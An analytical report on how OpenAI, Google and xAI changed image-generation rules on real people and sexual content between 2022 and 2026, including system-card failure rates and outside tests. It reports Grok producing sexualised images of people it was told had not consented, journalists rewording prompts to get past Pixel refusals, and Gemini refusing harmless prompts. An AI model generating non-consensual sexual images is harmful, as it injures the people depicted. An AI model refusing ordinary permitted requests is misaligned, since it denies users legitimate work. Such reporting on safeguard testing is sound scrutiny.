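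The new text also let people make videos from photographs of family and friends. OpenAI gave "creative expression and connection" as the reason. Users had to attest that everyone pictured had consented. OpenAI promised stricter filters for these videos than for those made with cameo, even stricter filters if a child appeared, and a watermark on any video users shared.

For the person in the photograph, the attestation was a weaker safeguard than the cameo one it replaced. With cameo, people recorded themselves, could withdraw permission and could see every video that included them. An attestation comes from the person making the video, who has the motive to lie. The stricter filters may have prevented the worst results, but they could not be used to confirm that the person shown had consented.

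OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing Sora, and the app stopped on 26 April. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that a spokesperson cited focus and the demand for computing power. The Verge, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, pointed to heavy use of computing power without the revenue to justify it. Disney had agreed to license its characters to Sora for three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the deal collapsed before any money changed hands. The closure ended the disputes over likeness in Sora, but OpenAI did not present it as a response to them.

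The launch post on OpenAI's site is still dated September 2025, but it refers to "characters", the name OpenAI later gave to cameo. OpenAI seems to have edited the page without marking the change, so the date on a company's post does not guarantee that the wording is original.

### OpenAI's image rules in 2026

OpenAI released two more image models in 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and 2.5 in September. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 warned that greater realism could, without safeguards, allow "more convincing deepfakes" of real people, and stated that such images violate the company's usage policies. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) repeated the warning.

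For both models, one system checks the text of each request before the image model receives it. A separate model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks any uploaded pictures and the finished image. In the April test of the standard mode, hostile prompts produced 3,112 images, of which 685 broke the rules. The checks caught 658 of those and missed 27, or about 4%. Because those 27 were less than 1% of all the images produced, OpenAI could report that 99.1% of the outputs were safe.

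In September, 1.09% of the hostile prompts given to the more capable version of Images 2.5 led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 in the same test. OpenAI noted that none of the differences in this measure was statistically significant, so the new model may be no safer than the old one. The figure for Images 2.0 was also nearly double its April figure of 0.9%, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test. Outsiders therefore cannot infer a trend by comparing figures from successive system cards.

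OpenAI's 2026 system cards are shorter than its March 2025 document and contain fewer rules. The 2025 document set out how OpenAI would handle public figures, living artists and photographs of children. The 2026 cards have no sections on these subjects and refer instead to the usage policies, whose clause on likeness depends on whether an image "could confuse authenticity". The cards do not state whether the opt-out list still exists.

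OpenAI also leaves out two measurements that would help settle the arguments of 2025. It no longer reports how often it refuses acceptable requests, so nobody can check whether satire and ordinary edits get through. Nor does it report a separate failure rate for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", which it puts in a catch-all category with religious satire and attempts to trick the model. The failure rate for that category was 1.64%, but the rate for fakes of real people could be much higher or lower.

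OpenAI strengthened its marking of images. In March 2025 it attached provenance metadata to every image. It added an invisible watermark in April 2026, and that September it adopted Google's SynthID.

### Does the new Model Spec leave outsiders less to test?

OpenAI arranged its Model Spec of 29 October 2026 around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend comes first, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says it made the changes because more capable models encounter situations their instructions do not cover, and so need to understand what people intend.

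A value is harder to test than a rule. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, barred the model from serving material unsuitable for a professional setting, such as "erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. Anyone could test that rule by asking for gore. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether a model acts "with care", because almost any answer can be described as careful. OpenAI was already considering whether to relax the 2024 rule, and later planned an adult mode for ChatGPT, which it shelved in March 2026.

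OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the February 2025 version as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse", which gave outsiders another way to compare the company's rules with its models' behavior. If a model refused for a reason missing from the document, either the model or the document was wrong.

The October revision removed less than the five headings suggest. Mowshowitz found that the red lines, which are the Spec's firmest commitments, had not changed, nor had the basic order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. Some parts became more specific. For example, the model may take a side when someone explicitly asks it to, but not because it guesses that the person wants to hear that side. An outsider can test this by asking the same question several times and hinting at a different opinion each time.

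Two of the changes make testing harder. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Passing them is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles those cases. Under a new subsection, the model should also take account of earlier conversations and memories, so two people can type the same request and properly receive different answers. A tester who finds a difference then has to work out whether it comes from the rule or from the account's history.

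OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). For generated images, the revision probably matters less than the switch to less detailed system cards, where OpenAI had put its concrete rules on public figures, artists and children.

### Google, 2022 to 2024

Google at first kept its image generator from the public. In May 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described Imagen, a Google model that produced photorealistic pictures from text. The researchers decided not to release the code or a public demonstration for the time being. They wrote that people could misuse such a model, and that they had trained it partly on material scraped from the web, including a dataset known to contain pornography, racist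 slurs and harmful stereotypes. Their own assessment found that Imagen favoured lighter skin and Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do, and that it was worse at drawing people than other things.

These reasons differ from OpenAI's and Apple's because only the first concerns what users might do. The others are defects in the model and its data, which a company can repair. The paper also left room for a later release by proposing to look for a responsible way to open the model to outsiders. In September 2022, IAPP was already reporting that Google would soon launch a generator.

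Google released Imagen in stages, first through narrow demonstrations and then to business customers. In February 2024 it added Imagen 2 to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. It also added SynthID watermarks, filtered out violent and sexual pictures, and blocked images of named people. The release did not contradict Google's 2022 decision to withhold Imagen, because that decision had been provisional. The new safeguards addressed concerns about misuse more directly than those about bias.

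The first crisis came from an attempt to reduce bias, one of the harms listed in the Imagen paper. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and users found that it did so even when they asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era or the founders of the United States. On 22 February 2024 Google paused the generation of all images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

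Google brought back images of people at the end of August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying customers. The company excluded photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. As worded, the rule on identifiable individuals was narrower than DALL-E's old ban because it did not cover cartoons of real people.

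In the same month Google took a much looser approach on its phones. The Pixel 9 came with Reimagine, a tool that lets users select part of a photograph and describe what should appear there. Google's earlier Magic Editor mostly moved or erased things the camera had captured. Isaac Reynolds, who managed the Pixel camera, told WIRED that such edits help people make a picture match their memory of a moment, even if it no longer matches the instant when they pressed the button. That reasoning fits edits such as making the sky bluer, but not adding an object that was never there.

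Journalists at The Verge soon used Reimagine to add car wrecks, smoking bombs, drug paraphernalia and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses to ordinary photographs. The tool refused some obvious requests, but rewording them got around the refusals. Google replied that it had policies and guardrails against abuse and would keep refining them. At launch it marked these edits only in the file's metadata, and it extended SynthID to them in February 2025. A test like The Verge's shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails or how many owners would try to get around it.

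In August 2024, Google would not let Gemini draw a lifelike senator, but its phone would add a convincing bomb to a photograph of a real street. The Gemini rule protects a person's likeness, but a fake image of an event can do harm without showing anyone's face. In December 2024, Google revised its general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The policy bars undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive and nonconsensual sexual images, with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

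### Did the early bans block satire, education and ordinary use?

The companies' case is most convincing for ordinary use. A ban on editing faces stopped people from fixing family photographs, and the refusals Jang described insulted users without protecting anyone. Gemini's refusals of harmless prompts also support the companies' case.

The argument from satire and education is sound, but it doesn't fully support the companies' changes. A ban on every image of a public figure blocks political cartoons, but a cartoonist doesn't usually need the result to pass for a photograph. A rule against lifelike images of identifiable people, like the one Google adopted for Gemini in August 2024, would have allowed cartoons and kept most of the protection. OpenAI allowed more in March 2025 and didn't explain why satire required photorealism. Some satire and historical reconstruction does need to look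 real, and might work well enough with a visible label, but that would have been a reason to require the label.

The King videos are the best test so far of the claim about history. OpenAI let Sora users make videos of historical figures, but within three weeks it apologetically blocked all videos of King, one of the most important of those figures. Thoughtful educational videos may also have existed but gone unnoticed, since crude ones spread faster and attract more reporting. OpenAI could have counted both kinds but has published no count.

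### The changes side by side

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Safeguard added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: faces in uploads, 2022 | No editing | Editing allowed | Ordinary uses | Better filters | Replaced by another safeguard |
| OpenAI: public figures in images, 2025 | No images | Adults allowed unless they opt out | Education, history, satire, politics | Opt-out list, content filters | Replaced by another safeguard |
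| Sora: living people, 2025 | Consent required | The same | Regret over failures | Stronger guardrails | Kept on paper but not in practice, then enforced better |
| Sora: the dead, 2025 | Allowed in practice | Estates can opt out | Families should decide | Block on King, others on request | Tightened |
| Sora: copyrighted characters, 2025 | Allowed unless owners opt out | Closer to opt-in | Owners want control | Finer controls | Tightened |
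| Sora: photographs of people, 2026 | Uploads restricted | Allowed if the user attests consent | Creative expression and connection | Stricter filters, watermark on sharing | Replaced by another safeguard; app closed |
| OpenAI: Model Spec, 2026 | Detailed style guidance | Five values; style adapts | Models need judgment | More guidance on context and oversight | Style rules mostly withdrawn, red lines kept |
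| Google: Imagen, 2022–2024 | No code or public demo | Public release | The 2022 decision was provisional | Filters, SynthID | Replaced by another safeguard |
| Google: people in Gemini, 2024 | Allowed, then paused | Allowed, except lifelike identifiable people and minors | Errors in tuning | Newer model, explicit exclusions | Narrowed |
| Google: Pixel editing, 2024 | Mostly move or erase | Add anything by description | Match the user's memory | Filters and metadata; SynthID in 2025 | Looser limit; filters easy to evade in tests |

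## Did xAI's promised limits on sexualised images hold?

Elon Musk's company xAI began with few limits and advertised the fact, whereas Apple began with strict limits and loosened them. xAI promised restrictions in January 2026, after users of its chatbot Grok had flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real women and children. The promise held fairly well for Grok's public posts on X, but much less well in private chats and on Grok's own website and app. xAI has given Canada's privacy regulator no figures showing how well its safeguards work there.

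### A "spicy" product with a rule about real people

xAI marketed Grok from the outset as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line Virginia's attorney general quotes in a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). By August 2025, Grok's video generator had a paid "spicy" feature that produced sexually explicit material, according to *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (Adarsh, 2025). Musk has said Grok is "supposed [to] allow upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as R-rated films do (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, IBTimes UK).

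The word "imaginary" matters because xAI's usage policy forbids pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, as well as the sexualisation of children. On paper, the company was therefore permissive about invented adults and strict about real people. That position is coherent but hard to enforce in a tool that edits uploaded photographs, because the software cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. xAI and X told Canadian investigators that they had no process for obtaining such consent and that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate".

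Those investigators published the fullest account of the episode, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.) It distinguishes three products, and most of the later argument turns on the differences between them:

- *The @Grok account.* Users tag it in a thread on X and it replies there, normally in public.
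- *Grok in X.* This is a chatbot inside the social network. Nobody else sees the results unless the user shares a link.
- *Standalone Grok.* This is a separate app and website, also private by default.

xAI gave @Grok the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July it brought in a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

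xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks in general and rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. It saw no need to assess @Grok separately, since the account was only another way to reach the same service. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because @Grok shows its pictures to everyone who can see the thread.

On 28 December the @Grok account apologised for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, and xAI says it began investigating that day. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) found that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

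### How many images were there?

Several groups tried to count the sexualised images. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored @Grok for 24 hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the result. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics published its analysis in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Times also made an estimate. The best-known figure, three million, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center studies online hate and disinformation, and Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X.

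| Who counted | Period | Method | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of everything @Grok posted | 85% sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | 6,700 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Analysis of over 20,000 images | 53% with people in minimal attire | No estimate |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; people checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
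| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | An AI tool sorted a random sample of 20,000 | 65% sexualised, photorealistic images of anyone | 11,400 |

The last two hourly figures are each total divided by the number of hours in its period. The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is close given how differently the groups defined a sexualised image.

The Center's arithmetic is correct. Its tool flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, which scales to about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok posted. Because the sample is so large, sampling error could change that total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

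The Center's estimate of three million images includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, as well as more overtly sexual ones. The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, and it says it cannot tell how many people had consented or whether the originals were already sexualised. Others have described the images less carefully. IBTimes UK calls them "explicit", and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes them as deepfakes, though some may show people who do not exist. Three million is therefore a sound estimate of the sexualised images in those posts, but at best an upper bound on the non-consensual ones.

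AI Forensics found that 2% of the images it analysed showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the share the Center reported for children. But AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge age and counted all such images, sexualised or not. The Center counted only sexualised images and had people confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

All these counts cover only what @Grok posted publicly. Nobody has a comparable figure for private use. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful images from standalone Grok.

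### What did xAI promise in January?

*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported Grok's announcement on 9 January that "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." xAI dates the change to 8 January. The announcement mentioned no exceptions, but xAI later said the limit applied only to the @Grok account. Free users of the standalone product kept some access. In its reply to the Canadian regulator's preliminary findings, xAI said it had barred them from the Imagine tab and rationed their access in the chat tab.

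A subscriber with a credit card on file is in theory easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and that identifying an offender afterwards doesn't change what the model will make. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The change did cut the number of images significantly, according to the Times.

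X announced further limits on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement's two main sentences, and TechSpot (2026) describes a third restriction. The three restrictions differ in scope.

| What X restricted | Product | Users | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | The Grok account | Everyone, including subscribers | No limit given |
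| Generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" | The Grok account and Grok in X | Everyone | Only "where it's illegal" |
| Creating or editing any image | The Grok account | Subscribers only | No limit given |

Under this wording, someone in a country without a relevant law could not have @Grok edit a photograph of a colleague to show them in a bikini, but could ask for a newly generated picture of the colleague in one. The sentence about editing does not mention Grok in X. Futurism reports that both xAI and X would block such images where they are illegal, which might extend that block to xAI's standalone product.

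Published accounts differ on what X promised. The Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) describes the editing ban as applying only where such images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it as applying in every jurisdiction, which fits X's wording better. X did not list the places where it considered the images illegal, so an outsider testing the block would first have to guess how the company interpreted each country's law.

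X also declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content", without naming a product or country. xAI later gave the Canadian regulator an equally broad account of the technical changes. It said that on 8 January it had stopped @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on 14 January it had applied the same measures to Grok in X and standalone Grok, for all users. The two sentences about clothing are therefore too narrow a standard for judging xAI.

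@Grok did improve. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before X's announcement late on the 14th, which fits xAI's claim that it had already changed the account on the 8th. Restricting images to subscribers would more easily explain a drop in their number than in the share that were sexualised. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in somewhat less revealing outfits.

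### Reuters' test of the chatbot

Reuters tested the Grok chatbot in two rounds. Its report, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, appeared on 3 February, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the full results. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the people pictured had not agreed. The reporters had in fact volunteered, so Reuters could test how Grok responded to a lack of consent without wronging anyone.

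| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Rate | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had also warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person. Reuters does not say how many refused requests carried the same warnings, so the figures cannot show whether a warning made refusal more likely. An image editor usually can't know whether the subject agreed, but that doesn't excuse these images, because the reporters had told Grok that the subjects had not.

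The rate fell by 14.4 percentage points between the rounds, but the samples are small enough that the fall could be due to chance. If Grok had not changed, the best estimate of its rate in both rounds would be the combined rate of 74 out of 98, or 75.5%. The difference between two rounds of this size would then have a standard error of about 8.8 points, which gives a z-score of about 1.6 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. This means that with no change in Grok, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one comparison in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3, so a substantial improvement is also possible.

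Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that the requests were independent and the two rounds were equivalent. Some requests followed others in the same conversation, so Grok's first answer may have influenced its second, and the batches of requests were not identical. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the two rounds.

Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two rounds, and Reuters often could not tell why. Sometimes Grok returned a generic error or no response, and sometimes it generated an image of a different, apparently invented person. It returned a message saying the request was inappropriate only seven times. Some of the other failures may have been technical faults rather than safeguards, in which case even the 67% figure overstates how well the safeguards worked.

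Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. This comparison is more telling than the change between Grok's two rounds because it shows other companies' products could recognise and refuse these requests at the time.

Whether the results show a broken promise depends on which promise they are judged against. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, and Reuters describes the product only as the Grok chatbot, as distinct from the public account. The editing ban of 14 January named only the Grok account, so a lawyer could argue that it did not cover the chatbot. But xAI told the Canadian regulator that every version of Grok had the new protections from 14 January, the day the test began. If so, the protections were in place and failed in most of Reuters' attempts. Engadget's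 *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) suggests that the failures also affected men.

Asked for comment, xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the message "Legacy Media Lies", which other reporters had also received that month.

### Grok's own site, and later checks

The standalone Grok website and app allowed worse images than any Reuters requested. AI Forensics reported on 20 January that users could generate far more explicit images there than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine material that seemed to show minors, and it alerted French regulators. The Times also found that the new restrictions did not extend to the app or website. Both findings are hard to reconcile with what xAI told Canada, unless xAI had installed measures that barely worked.

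In April an NBC News review found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images that users had posted on X within a month, according to NewsX. xAI told NBC News it wanted to review the findings, then did not answer further questions. Most of the images were gone from X the next day. After publication, X said it strictly prohibits users from making "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" or using its tools "to undress real people", and that xAI had extensive safeguards.

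WIRED examined hundreds of public links on Grok.com in June and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a US congresswoman, some of them photorealistic. IBTimes UK and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relay WIRED's findings. xAI and X did not reply to WIRED, but the material soon disappeared.

The site hides the dates of its images, so finding such material there does not prove that Grok would still make it in June. But some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, which suggests that at least some of the material was recent. WIRED also tried the troubling prompts on Grok's rivals. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one request and fulfilled another, so the contrast with Grok was less clear than in Reuters' test. WIRED's test is the latest outside test, but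 it gives no success rate for Grok to compare with January's 82% and 67%.

The same investigation contains the best evidence in xAI's favour. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums, who had no reason to flatter xAI and are among the people most likely to notice a working filter, were complaining about the tighter moderation.

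In March, X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator noted that X had not given a baseline for this figure. AI Forensics had measured a much steeper fall in @Grok's posts, but it counted skimpy clothing rather than violations. In its findings of 11 June, the regulator credited the companies with a layered set of safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove clothing, but concluded that they had not shown that the safeguards worked. It also criticised them for taking more than ten days after starting their crisis protocol to introduce the first technical limits.

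xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, partly over the January statements, the company replied that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends or otherwise acts against their accounts and notifies the police. Rankin quotes no figures from the company on how often its safeguards work.

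The wording has narrowed since January, from "revealing clothing such as bikinis" to "explicit", and most of what Reuters obtained arguably isn't explicit. The blame in the November reply also falls on users, whereas X described a limit on the product in January. A short reply to a lawsuit doesn't cancel an earlier commitment, but someone testing Grok now would have to decide whether the limit still covers bikinis.

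xAI tightened its principle for the @Grok account, with some failures. In January, it still stated the principle for the private chatbot and the standalone product but did not follow it. By June there were signs of improvement in those two products, but no outsider had measured it. xAI refused the Canadian regulator's request to suspend Grok Imagine until it could prove its safeguards worked, but agreed to supply quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence of how well they work, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

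## What does debate inside a company change?

Craig Federighi mentioned "lots of debates internally" when he explained why Apple's first photo tool did so little, and Joanne Jang cited OpenAI's debates when defending its looser image rules. Neither said who had argued for what. OpenAI's internal argument over an "adult mode" for ChatGPT is much better documented, because people who took part talked to newspapers. OpenAI shelved that feature, though probably not because its opponents had persuaded everyone. At xAI, Meta and Microsoft, similar internal warnings seem to have changed little until outsiders heard of them.

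### ChatGPT's adult mode

In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet," according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. He agreed that such an avatar would make people spend more time in the app. He said OpenAI could do many things that would "juice growth" but conflict with its long-term goal of serving its users, and that "sometimes we do get tempted".

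In October, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to film ratings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out.

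The two statements don't directly contradict each other, since erotic text is not an avatar and Altman promised nothing by saying "yet." But his reason in August, that such a feature would hold people's attention at the expense of their interests, could also apply to erotic text. In October he cited adults' freedom instead, and did not say whether his earlier reason still applied.

Altman did not tell his employees about the announcement in advance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI only hours before it. Much of the reported debate therefore took place after the public promise, when backing down would be embarrassing.

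OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and all eight members opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead regardless. OpenAI employees also worried about compulsive use, users wanting ever more extreme material, and chatbots displacing real relationships.

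After the December date passed, OpenAI postponed the feature a second time in early March, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. The company said other products came first and acknowledged that internal concerns and technical challenges had contributed to the delay, but insisted that adult mode was still coming. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

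Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed people. Their accounts, as other outlets relay them, overlap on several points:

| Point | Wall Street Journal, earlier in March | Financial Times, 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Delayed, still coming | Shelved with no date |
| Age prediction | About 12% of minors taken for adults, at one point | Error of about 10% |
| Forbidden material | Trouble blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material | Models also produced bestiality and incest |
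| Staff objections | Compulsive use, escalation, lost relationships | Poor fit with OpenAI's mission |

This agreement is reassuring, but the same people may have talked to both papers. OpenAI confirmed the main fact, telling the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). The company also said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The accounts of the council's vote, the error rates and the investors' objections come from the newspapers' sources.

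### What did the error rate measure?

OpenAI planned to use software to predict users' ages instead of checking their identities. The Next Web takes the Financial Times figure to mean that the software could misjudge about one user in ten. If the error rate were the same for all ages, the software would treat about 100 of every 1,000 minors as adults, and the same share of adults as minors.

Software that checks users' ages can have the same overall error rate whether it wrongly shuts out adults or lets in minors. If it makes 100 mistakes among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, its error rate is 10%. Those mistakes could shut out 100 adults and let in no minors, or let in all 100 minors and shut out no adults.

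The Wall Street Journal's figure is more useful because it measures the error that matters for protecting children. At one point the software mistook about 12% of underage users for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's underage users at about 100 million a week, so about 12 million would have been misjudged. Many of them would never have asked for erotica, while some minors whom the software judged correctly would have got around the check. The rate may also have fallen since. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* gives the Financial Times figure as "over 10 percent", so the two papers may have been describing the same measurement.

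OpenAI could have let in fewer minors by treating every user whose age was in doubt as a child, as it had done with uploaded photographs. But that would have shut out more adults, and Altman had promised to treat adults as adults. His principle depended on telling adults from minors, and in October he had said OpenAI was confident it could.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI also had technical problems unrelated to age. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used training data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. A ban on all erotica is easier to enforce than a ban on only illegal erotica, which requires the model to write some things and refuse others that closely resemble them. Still, difficulties like these explain a delay better than an indefinite halt, because a company that badly wants a feature usually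 keeps working on it.

The advisers' objections alone cannot explain the timing, because OpenAI carried on for about two months after hearing them. But OpenAI now says it needs research on emotional attachment, which was one of the council's main worries, and one that better age checks would not remove.

Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder. Some investors disagreed. Two people told the Financial Times that they saw a "relatively small upside" and a risk to OpenAI's reputation. According to The Next Web, this may have been the decisive objection. The timing fits that explanation. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed its video app Sora that same week and was dropping what its executives called peripheral projects.

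Safety and commercial concerns are hard to separate here, because an adviser's warning about suicide was also a warning about liability. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that week it listed them among the top risks to its business.

Unsolved technical problems most likely delayed the feature long enough for the other objections to accumulate. If OpenAI had met its December date, the feature would already have been in use when the council gave its verdict in January. Investors probably had the deciding influence, but that is an inference from the timing and a few anonymous sources.

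By early September 2026, OpenAI had not revived the plan or set a launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). In August, it tightened its limits on explicit sexual content for users it identifies as 13 to 17, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested that teen version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

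OpenAI has not retracted its principle of treating adults like adults, but so far it has not applied that principle to erotica. The case is unusual because the unfulfilled promise was to loosen a restriction.

### Warnings at xAI and Microsoft

Employees at Elon Musk's companies objected to Grok's image tools well before the flood of sexualised pictures in January 2026. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety teams also struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact.

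xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That is strikingly few, but the team was responsible for major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so its size doesn't by itself explain the failure over images.

xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 it had changed that rule. One person who worked on the image generator said they were told that labelling AI nudes of people was fine. xAI had also asked employees on its data team to sign a waiver accepting that their work would expose them to sexual and violent content. Employees who disliked the new direction could sign or look for another job, but xAI did not use the waiver to invite debate about whether the direction was right.

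Microsoft engineer Shane Jones spent three months trying to get the company to act. He had found that Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, added harmful content to harmless requests. The prompt "car accident" tended to produce sexualised images at random, according to ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Unlike the faults at xAI, this one occurred when the user had not asked for anything objectionable.

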